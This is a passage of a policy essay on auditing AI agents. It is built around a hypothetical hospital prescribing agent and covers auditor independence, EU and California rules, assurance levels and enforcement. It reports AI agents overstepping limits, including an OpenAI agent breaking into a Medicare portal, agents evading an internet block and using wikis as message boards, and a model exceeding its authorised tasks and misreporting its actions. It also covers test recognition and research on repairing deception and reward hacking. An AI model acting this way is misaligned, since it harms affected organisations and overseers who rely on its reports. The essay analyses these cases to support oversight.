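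Shortening the task may be better. If a pharmacist approves every order and a doctor reviews the whole treatment each morning, the agent never works for more than a day without someone checking the result, so the hospital mainly needs evidence about what can go wrong in a day.

### Are mandates premature?

The debate over whether to require audits before good measures exist predates most of these findings. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records comments on both sides. TechNet, an industry association, thought it premature to mandate independent audits. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, called third-party audits an immature way to detect or reduce bias. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

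Supporters replied that the market alone would not produce good audits. The trade union federation AFL-CIO thought voluntary evaluations insufficient. Another commenter, Farley, argued that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all. NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards and the burden on small businesses, but supported requiring independent evaluations "where warranted", partly because a requirement would encourage better methods.

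Guha, Lawrence and colleagues made the sceptical case in more depth in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They warned that a rule may depend on technology that doesn't exist or a technical consensus that nobody has reached, and they saw no government agency with the position and resources to audit AI. Such rules can be ineffective or harmful.

The sceptics have a stronger case now than they had then, at least on alignment. Even a developer with full access to its own models can't be sure what their test scores mean. OpenAI states that exhaustive testing is impossible and that it relies on proxies. Seth and Sankarapu add that haste, competition between countries and convenience push regulators towards the easiest tests. Once an easy test counts as proof under one law, they argue, lawmakers are likely to reuse it in later ones. They describe this as an inference, not a proven mechanism,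 but it is the best reason to worry about an early mandate. Such a mandate could give a weak test official standing for years.

The evidence that mandates lead to new measurement methods is mixed. The EU AI Act prompted a large programme of standards, but the standards were late, and the EU had to postpone the duties that depended on them. A legal duty can also produce information without any new method. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test but said little about how this affected the model's behaviour. A regulator with a mandate could have required the company to report the size of that effect, while cheema could only ask it to publish more.

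Much of the disagreement goes away when the claims are considered separately. Auditors can already check permissions, logs, approval procedures and dose errors, so a hospital regulator would seem to gain little by waiting. Bias is slightly different because reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict, as Guha and colleagues point out, but a regulator can choose one and explain why.

There is no adequate measure of hidden objectives. If a law demanded proof that a system has none, developers would probably submit confident documents with little evidence behind them. The law could instead require developers to report what they looked for, how they looked and how uncertain they remain. Companies can do this when they want to. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in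 its cybersecurity tests. A hospital that read such a statement would still not know what its agent was trying to do, but it would have a good reason to keep the emergency release out of the agent's reach.

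## Who carries out the audits and who checks the auditors

Auditing the hypothetical hospital means running its 78,000 test drafts, reading its logs and checking whether its pharmacists look at what they approve. The hospital or the start-up that sold it the agent could do much of this, but both want a favourable result. An outsider is more likely to report a bad one, but would have to understand both language models and hospital pharmacies, have access to the evidence, and not depend on the hospital or the start-up for next year's work. Few organisations meet all these conditions.

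### Six kinds of auditor

The ratings in this table are rough, and individual organisations will differ.

| Candidate | Authority | Sector knowledge | AI skill | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Whatever management gives it | High | High at a developer, usually low at a hospital | Best of all | Lowest |
| Accounting firm | None beyond its contract | Good on controls and records | Mostly hired in | By contract | Strict professional rules, but the client pays |
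| Specialised AI evaluator | None beyond its contract | Low outside AI | High | What the developer grants | Needs the developer's goodwill |
| Notified body | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate | High for its own products | Still developing | A legal right, with limits | Legally separate, but the manufacturer chooses and pays |
| Sector regulator | Can order changes | High | Usually low | Can often demand records | High, apart from political pressure |
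| Government AI institute | Usually none | Low outside security | High | Mostly by agreement | High, apart from political pressure |

An internal team will always do most of the checking, because it is there every day and has direct access to the logs. But Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too close to the company to give credible assurance on their own. A hospital's safety team, for example, may be willing to criticise the agent but hesitate to recommend withdrawing it a month after the board announced the purchase.

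Accounting firms are used to testing whether an organisation follows its own procedures, which is most of what the Illinois audit asks. They would find it harder to judge whether 500 staged cases were realistic. A specialised evaluator such as METR could judge that, but might not know that a ward prints its orders during a network failure. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining them, with a lead auditor who hires specialists and answers for the whole report. They think the lead auditor should perhaps sign it personally, since signatures have improved audits of company accounts. (They also see the danger that a lead auditor merely lends its name to a subcontractor who does all the work.)

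Proposals differ over how much of the auditing governments should do themselves. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would from the outset have the US government test models, inspect developers' safety practices, and decide whether each developer's own framework is adequate. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will be skilled and fast enough.

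Brundage and colleagues also want a government-approved body to supervise the auditors, so the disagreement is mainly about whether governments can hire people with the necessary skills. A hospital regulator that can't test a language model itself can still choose who does and decide how to act on the results.

### Where the EU requires an outsider

A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to assess products before companies sell them. The EU AI Act requires assessment by a notified body for only some high-risk systems.

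AI in a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, so it needs a notified body if the product does. Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Most of those standards are unfinished, so these providers would currently have little choice but to use a notified body.

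For the other listed uses, including safety components in electricity, gas, water and road traffic, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and can sell the system. A company can therefore sell AI that helps balance a power grid without any outside assessment under the Act, although authorities can investigate later.

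According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI, so it seemed appropriate to limit their role "at least in an initial phase". The Act also lets the European Commission extend compulsory outside assessment to critical infrastructure without a new law. That would be the shortest route to an EU mandate if there were enough qualified notified bodies. Member states had until August 2, 2025, to name the authorities that designate and supervise these bodies, and many missed the deadline.

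The hypothetical hospital agent would probably get more scrutiny than the grid system. If it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, a notified body would review the start-up's documents and could demand more tests or run its own. As a last resort, the notified body could ask for access to the trained model. But the start-up can't hand over weights that belong to the large company, so the notified body might get no more access than the start-up has.

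EU medical device law also requires the notified body to audit the manufacturer at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. This is already close to a mandate for repeated outside checks, but it covers only the product as the start-up supplies it. A notified body could approve the agent every year without learning that one hospital had given the agent's account permission to use the emergency release.

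### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to use one. Mondaq describes the laws as creating two tiers, one compulsory for auditors and the other voluntary.

AB 1405 creates the compulsory tier. From January 1, 2029, an auditor must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering or conducting a "covered" audit in California, which is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor has to supply:

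- its name and contact details;
- the laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it has;
- a description of its services;
- a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards.

This is mostly disclosure, and an auditor with no certifications could apparently disclose that and still register. The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor can't evaluate its own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. If the invented start-up's engineer left to join an audit firm, she would have to wait a year before auditing the dose table she had written.

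Every report must state the limits of the audit and how to fix the deficiencies it found. Auditors must keep their records for at least ten years. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, the agency may investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law treats licensed accountants as already meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements. That is sensible for conflicts of interest, but an accounting licence does not show whether its holder can test an agent.

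SB 813 creates the voluntary tier. Under it, the agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO), which must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems and identify suitable measures and methods. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) adds that the agency must convene working groups on standards and report their findings to the legislature. Designated IVOs must report every year on their methods, their governance and any funding relevant to their independence.

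A company could still have reasons to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the company was audited under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a patient sued a start-up over a wrong dose, the start-up could use its audit report in its defence, and the court would decide how much weight to give the report. That could encourage audits, but it might also encourage companies to look for auditors who find few problems.

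The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on September 18, moved the deadline for the IVO application rules from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027. The agency must set up the registry for ordinary auditors by December 1, 2027. He also asked for advice on stronger measures, including having IVOs verify developers' published frameworks and risk assessments using standards that an IVO had judged adequate, which would let IVOs approve the standards for their own work.

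### The proposal for compulsory oversight

California's Government Operations Agency produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from four outside experts and the state's emergency office. According to the Governor's press release of November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the document recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies. Independent testing would be compulsory at every stage of training, development and deployment.

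The agency would divide the work between the state and the verifiers. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and carry out ongoing assessments. They would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer sends the state a copy it has redacted itself.

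The recommendations also address auditors' incentives. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise. California would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hired their own. The article quotes Rif Saurous, a METR employee with no obvious reason to exaggerate, telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs".

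Another recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The surcharge would raise money from the companies that can best afford it. But it would also add more to the cost of a thorough audit than a superficial one, which a flat levy on developers would avoid.

None of this is binding unless the legislature acts, and members could introduce bills starting December 7. The proposal covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not require anyone to check the hypothetical hospital agent. Its coauthors argue that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later. This seems plausible for the rules on licensing and conflicts of interest, but the tests would need new work, because testing whether a model helps with weapons does not show whether an agent waits for a pharmacist.

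Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more gradual view in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to California's existing law, SB 53. They describe a bargain in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies verify the claims. They call this a critical first step and say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The state report would also go further on the "trust" side of the bargain, because developers would no longer choose their own minimum standards.

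### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. One auditor might accept the manager's word that no order in the invented hospital skipped approval, while another might compare every order with the software's log. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues designed for frontier developers let readers tell such audits apart.

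| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Behavioural access to several versions; some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
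| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; decision records; interviews across departments | The company's own test results could be reproduced, and it followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; power to examine any decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
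| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; checks on hardware | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the areas examined are typical and that nobody is actively lying. AAL-3 removes most of those assumptions but still depends on the monitoring equipment and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with the verification of arms control treaties.

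They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. These dates and the costs were forecasts with a good deal of uncertainty.

The AAL scale mostly measures whether a company could mislead its auditors, so even an audit at the top level would not establish whether a model has hidden objectives. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques.

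The idea, if not the exact levels, would transfer fairly well to hospitals. An auditor who spent three weeks running staged cases through the ordering software could state that the conclusion assumes the hospital's list of permissions is complete. A regulator would then know which assumption to check if something went wrong.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Neither promise is legally binding. In an order signed later that month, Newsom asked whether California should require every large frontier developer to embed designated IVOs on site for periodic audits and evaluations. Testing at every stage, as the state report recommends, would be hard without this or some similar arrangement.

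An embedded evaluator can learn about a change before it takes effect. Suppose the large company behind the invented hospital's agent plans to retrain its model to finish tasks faster. An evaluator at the planning meeting could ask that afternoon whether the new training rewards the model for skipping approvals, while an annual auditor might read about the change eight months later.

Working side by side for months also makes people reluctant to embarrass each other, and an evaluator may hope for a job at the company. Some safeguards are fairly cheap. The evaluator's employer could rotate staff every year or two, the contract could guarantee the right to report problems to a regulator, and a public body could pay the fees. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3, so an embedded evaluator paid by the company would fall short of that level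 even with the continuing access it calls for.

Embedding an evaluator at the large company also doesn't cover what happens downstream. That evaluator can't see the hospital's emergency release, and few hospitals need their own resident AI evaluator.

### What happened when the client stopped choosing

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

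About half the plants carried on as before, choosing and paying their own auditors. The experiment changed several things at once for the others:

1. Each plant received an auditor at random.
2. The auditor's fee was fixed and came from a central pool.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched the repeated measurements.

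Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

The plants in the Gujarat experiment got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. California's idea of assigning auditors covers only the first of these. A legislator who wanted the Gujarat result would be safer copying all of them.

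The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A technician can measure the gas in a chimney again and compare the result with a numerical limit. Anyone can likewise check the invented hospital's dose claim by comparing a draft with the table of limits. But no second reading could show that an auditor was wrong about hidden objectives, so bonuses could not be tied to accuracy.

Randomly assigning auditors works best when they are interchangeable. Many firms could measure smoke, but only a few can investigate a frontier model, and some of those will have conflicts of interest. Pressure to please the client probably also affects AI audits differently. An auditor who invents a smoke reading is committing fraud, while an AI evaluator can choose easier test cases and report the results truthfully. Repeating the measurements would catch an invented reading, but it would not reveal that the test cases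 were too easy unless someone else also reviewed how they were chosen.

### A small field with many connections

Many experts in AI auditing have worked for the companies they would audit, or hold shares in them. People also change jobs quickly. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The guide discloses these moves, and there is nothing improper about them. But a rule excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would leave very few auditors.

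Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a lead auditor could not own a direct stake in the audited company, but specialists with a disclosed stake could do narrower work under the lead's supervision. Someone who had recently left a developer might still contribute as a subcontractor on a limited task.

The auditor's dependence on a single client is harder to fix. Rules in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven equal clients to stay within 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, and they would all have to share one auditor. Brundage and colleagues wonder whether the threshold should be higher for AI, and note that an audit firm could also serve other AI companies. A mandate in critical sectors would create hundreds of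 such clients, which might make auditors less dependent on the large developers.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. California's suggestion that officials might assign the audits is a start, but it is still only a recommendation.

### Checking the checkers

Financial auditors make many mistakes even though their profession is mature and has strict rules. Since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In its 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion. This was down from 46% in 2023. Among the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

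Inspectors choose many of the audits they review because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, financial auditors have had decades to settle their methods, and they mostly work with quantities that everyone defines the same way. The first AI auditors are unlikely to do better.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's agency would have some of these powers over licensed IVOs if the legislature adopted the state report. Neither plan will work if the supervisor only reads the auditors' paperwork, because the paperwork looks fine even when a result is false.

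The supervisor could copy Gujarat's repeated measurements. Suppose an auditor staged 500 cases at the invented hospital and recorded 50 violations as passes. If an inspector picked 25 cases at random and read the logs, the chance of finding at least one false pass would be about:

1 − (1 − 50/500)²⁵ = 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

With only 5 false passes, the chance falls to about 22%. A small sample can therefore expose an auditor who is careless or dishonest on a large scale, but finding occasional mistakes would take a larger one.

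An inspector checking an auditor's work should read the original logs before rerunning any tests. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an agent that used the emergency release in one run may wait for the pharmacist in the next. New runs can help check the overall failure rate, but they can't prove that the auditor misreported a particular case. Auditors would therefore have to keep complete logs, and California's requirement to keep supporting documents for ten years should help ensure that they do.

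### Are there enough auditors?

Accreditation in this field is most developed for management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. A national accreditation body checks the certifier, which checks the company. Regulators could extend this working chain of supervision.

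Like the EU's EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures, not how often its AI agent bypasses the pharmacist. California's SB 813 handles this reasonably well, according to Mondaq. It requires the state's agency to let companies reuse such audits where they satisfy substantially similar requirements, but someone must first determine what those audits don't cover.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests that countries have made more progress in writing standards than in checking compliance with them. The conference, a Beijing-based organisation, reviewed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only 10 had them for independent verification and continuing compliance review. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety auditing,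 and around a third had them for managing the permissions of AI agents and tracing who is responsible for them.

The review records whether arrangements exist, not how many audits they can handle. A country with one excellent testing institute could still be unable to audit a hundred hospitals. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and that group did better overall, so results worldwide would presumably be worse. The World Internet Conference warns against treating the sample as a ranking.

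Public institutes could fill part of the gap. In the United States, the think tank IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. If CAISI spent all of that on audits, it could pay for about 84 a year at the lowest estimate for AAL-2, about $1 million each. That would be more than enough for the leading developers.

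AI specialists could not feasibly audit hospitals one at a time. The United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, and auditing each at the low end of the AAL-1 cost range would cost $1.8 billion a year. Hospital audits should be much cheaper than audits of frontier developers, but the calculation shows why a mandate can't require a full team of AI specialists to audit every deployer. The specialists would have to examine each model once, for everyone who uses it, and leave the local work to people who already inspect hospitals.

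### Who would do what for the hospital agent

For the invented agent, a workable division of labour might look like this:

| Job | Who does it | Who checks that work |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checks of doses, approvals and shift reports | The hospital | The annual auditor, against the original logs |
| Tests before an update | The start-up, then the hospital on its own cases | The annual auditor, with cases that neither has seen |
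| Audit of the large company and its model | A specialised evaluator with AAL-2 access | The government AI institute |
| Audit of the start-up's product | In the EU, a notified body; elsewhere, an accredited auditor | The authority that designated or accredited it |
| Annual audit of the agent on the wards | A hospital inspector, a pharmacist from another hospital and an AI tester | The hospital regulator, by rereading a random sample of logs |
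| Decision on whether the agent may continue | The hospital regulator | The courts |

The regulator would keep a list of approved auditors, assign them at random after excluding those with conflicts of interest, and pay them from a levy on the hospitals. A hospital could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as a family connection, but it couldn't request the previous year's auditor.

Sharing makes the cost bearable. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same agent. An audit of the large company costs $1 million, an audit of the start-up $300,000, and each annual hospital visit $15,000, including fresh test runs:

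cost per hospital = ($1,000,000 + $300,000) / 200 + $15,000 = $21,500

A levy of $25,000 a year from each hospital would cover this and leave $700,000 a year for checking the auditors. For a hospital with 2 million drafts a year, the levy is just over a cent per draft. Banks that used the same model could also share the cost of the first audit.

Under this arrangement, auditors can miss a risk that appears only when their findings are combined. The evaluator at the large company may find that the new model is more inclined to work around obstacles, while the team at the hospital finds a permission that nobody uses. Either finding alone might look minor. The regulator should therefore receive both reports in full and assign a staff member to read them together.

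The visits would require relatively few staff. If each hospital takes ten person-days a year, 200 hospitals take 2,000, or about ten full-time staff. A regulator could probably train existing inspectors for most of these jobs. It couldn't train investigators of frontier models this way, so it would have to share them with the regulators of every other sector.

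## Acting on the results: reports, correction and enforcement

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's agent fails its annual audit. The supplier has recently changed the model, and 16 of the 78,000 test drafts exceed the dose limit, but the schedule allows only three. That is about 1 draft in 5,000, twice the rate the hospital permits. The agent will still write about 5,500 drafts tomorrow, and patients need their medicine. Someone has to record the finding, tell the right people and decide what the agent may do in the meantime.

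### What a usable report contains

A report that said only "failed" would not help with any of this. For the invented agent, it would need at least these parts:

| Part | What the auditor writes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, instructions, permissions and wards examined; a trial in intensive care was left out | Readers assume that the audit covered every agent in the hospital |
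| Access | Behavioural access and complete logs; the large company refused to share its own test results | A refusal looks like a clean result |
| Methods | How the auditor chose the fictitious patients, and who wrote them | Nobody can repeat the test or criticise it |
| Findings | 16 drafts over the limit, 11 of them for patients with kidney failure, who account for 10% of drafts | The hospital doesn't know what to restrict |
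| Confidence | The true rate is probably between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 8,500, if the test drafts resemble real ones | Readers take 1 in 5,000 as exact |
| Lapse | The conclusion ends with a new model version, permission or patient group, or after 12 months | The hospital relies on a result about a system it no longer uses |

The hospital must be able to observe the conditions for lapse, such as the supplier announcing a new version or the nightly comparison changing markedly. A condition like "if the model changes materially" doesn't work, because the hospital can't see the model.

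According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it is still an open question how auditors should explain technical results to other people. For a hospital board, a yearly count is probably the plainest explanation. At the measured rate, the agent would exceed the limit about 400 times a year, but the hospital had agreed to fewer than 200.

### Who sees the full version

The regulator and the hospital need the full report. The start-up needs enough of the failed cases to repair the agent, and every other hospital that uses the same version needs a warning the same day. The public should learn which claims the agent met, the measured rates and the restrictions that the regulator imposed. The public version should leave out patient details, unrepaired security holes and the unseen test cases. It would be safer for the regulator to make these redactions than for the audited company,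 which makes them in Illinois.

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

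- **June 19:** The agent enters the portal.
- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of old runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11:** Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** The agency confirms the vulnerability, rates the impact as low and takes the portal offline.
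- **September 19:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it emailed the agency, and the portal stayed online for 88 days after the agent had entered it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports him saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email. A mandate therefore can't rely on the affected organisation to notice a breach.

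Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have expired on August 15, but a deadline for the sender would not have made anyone open the email sooner. On September 19, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia still said he would be happy to contact the AI Safety Institute "next week". A mandate also needs one staffed address for each sector, an acknowledgement within hours, and automatic copies to the government's AI specialists.

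The same official planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Secrecy makes sense while a vulnerability is open, but the portal had already been offline for three days. A legal deadline for publication, such as 30 days after the repair and no more than 90 days after the notice, would prevent either side from delaying for its own convenience.

OpenAI has sent such notices to more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. In September it acknowledged that agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after a news report about one of the sites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

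### Choosing a consequence

A fine, such as Illinois's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation, may make a company more careful next time. It does not stop the faulty agent from operating, so a regulator also needs powers over the agent itself.

| Consequence | When it suits | In the invented hospital | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction by a deadline | Another safeguard catches most of the errors | The start-up has 14 days to repair the doses | The fault continues meanwhile |
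| Restricted use | The fault affects one drug, ward or group | Doctors write the orders for patients with kidney failure | Staff must be able to identify those patients reliably |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault came with an update | The start-up restores the last version that passed | The old version may be insecure or no longer exist |
| Suspension | The agent could seriously harm a patient and nothing else would stop it | The hospital switches off the agent's account | The work still has to be done |

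The regulator can set the deadline by estimating how much harm different deadlines would allow. In 14 days, the agent would write about 15 over-limit drafts. If pharmacists catch 95% of them, fewer than one would reach a ward on average, compared with about five under a 90-day deadline.

Restricting the agent to patients without kidney failure may be better still. Patients with kidney failure account for 10% of the agent's work and 11 of the 16 errors. The other five errors came from about 70,000 drafts, a rate of 1 in 14,000, which is within the hospital's limit. The restriction could start that evening, but the auditor would have to test the restricted agent again, because five errors are too few to prove that it meets the limit.

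Returning to the earlier version would be the obvious choice if the start-up still had it. The purchase contract should therefore require the start-up to keep the last passing version ready for use, and to get the same promise from the large company.

Acting on audit results is easier before anyone depends on the system. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, so no customer lost a service. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and didn't always report accurately what it had done.

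The case shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result at a commercial cost. We can learn less from it about how a mandate would work, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold and made the decision. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them. An outsider can't tell whether the same scores would stop the next release.

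Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against unauthorised behaviour. A supplier that trains an agent to complete more orders could likewise make it more willing to skip approval. After a repair, the auditor should repeat the tests the agent had passed as well as the one it failed.

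### Why suspension is hard, and what the fallback must be

If a doctor needs three minutes to write an order, replacing the agent's 5,500 daily drafts takes 275 hours, or about 34 eight-hour shifts. The hospital presumably doesn't have 34 spare doctors, and those it does have would be tired and out of practice. If they exceeded the limit once in 1,000 orders, they would make five or six such errors a day, compared with about one for the faulty agent. A regulator should compare the agent with what would immediately replace it, and on these figures suspending the agent would be more dangerous than keeping it running.

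The comparison changes if the agent has found a way around the pharmacists. The error rate then matters less, because nobody is catching the errors. Whether or not the hospital is ready, it has to switch the agent off.

A regulator that can't suspend an agent without endangering patients also has little power over its supplier, who knows this. So the fallback has to exist before the first audit. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both failed worldwide in July 2026, as the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) records, so a hospital could lose its agent on a day when no regulator has done anything. For the invented hospital, a mandate could require:

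- a list of the orders that can't wait, such as insulin and antibiotics, and the staff who would write them in the first hour;
- a copy of every patient's current medicines that staff can open when the agent's software is off;
- a way of working that doesn't use the same model, since a second agent is no fallback if both suppliers buy from the same large company;
- a switch for each function, so that the hospital can stop new prescriptions and let the agent go on listing the old ones;
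- a drill each month, in which one ward works a shift without the agent and reports how long its orders took.

The switch also has to work quickly. When one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet block during training in September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The hospital agent drafts about 570 orders in that time.

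If only one hospital had to stop using an agent, it might borrow doctors from its neighbours. But if the regulator suspends an agent that 200 hospitals use, they need almost 6,900 extra shifts a day between them and have nobody to borrow from. The regulator would have to suspend the most dangerous function first and the rest in stages. People can't take over from an agent that balances a power grid from second to second, so the operator would need a conventional automatic controller ready to do so.

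### Repairing the agent without spoiling the retest

Repairs to a model may soon be quick and cheap, at least for faults that somebody can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small, openly available model, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours:

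1. An agent reads earlier research and its colleagues' results, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the model on three to five public tests and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly declined.
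5. The result goes on a shared leaderboard.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, an ordinary average would give 63%, but the geometric mean gives 43%. If it made no improvement on the third test, its overall score would be zero, so an agent couldn't win by excelling only on the easy tests.

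Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved results on another test the agents had never seen. The agents did better than experienced researchers on the seven failures for which the researchers had proposed methods. The researchers had no chance to revise their proposals, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

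In a further trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, repaired an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

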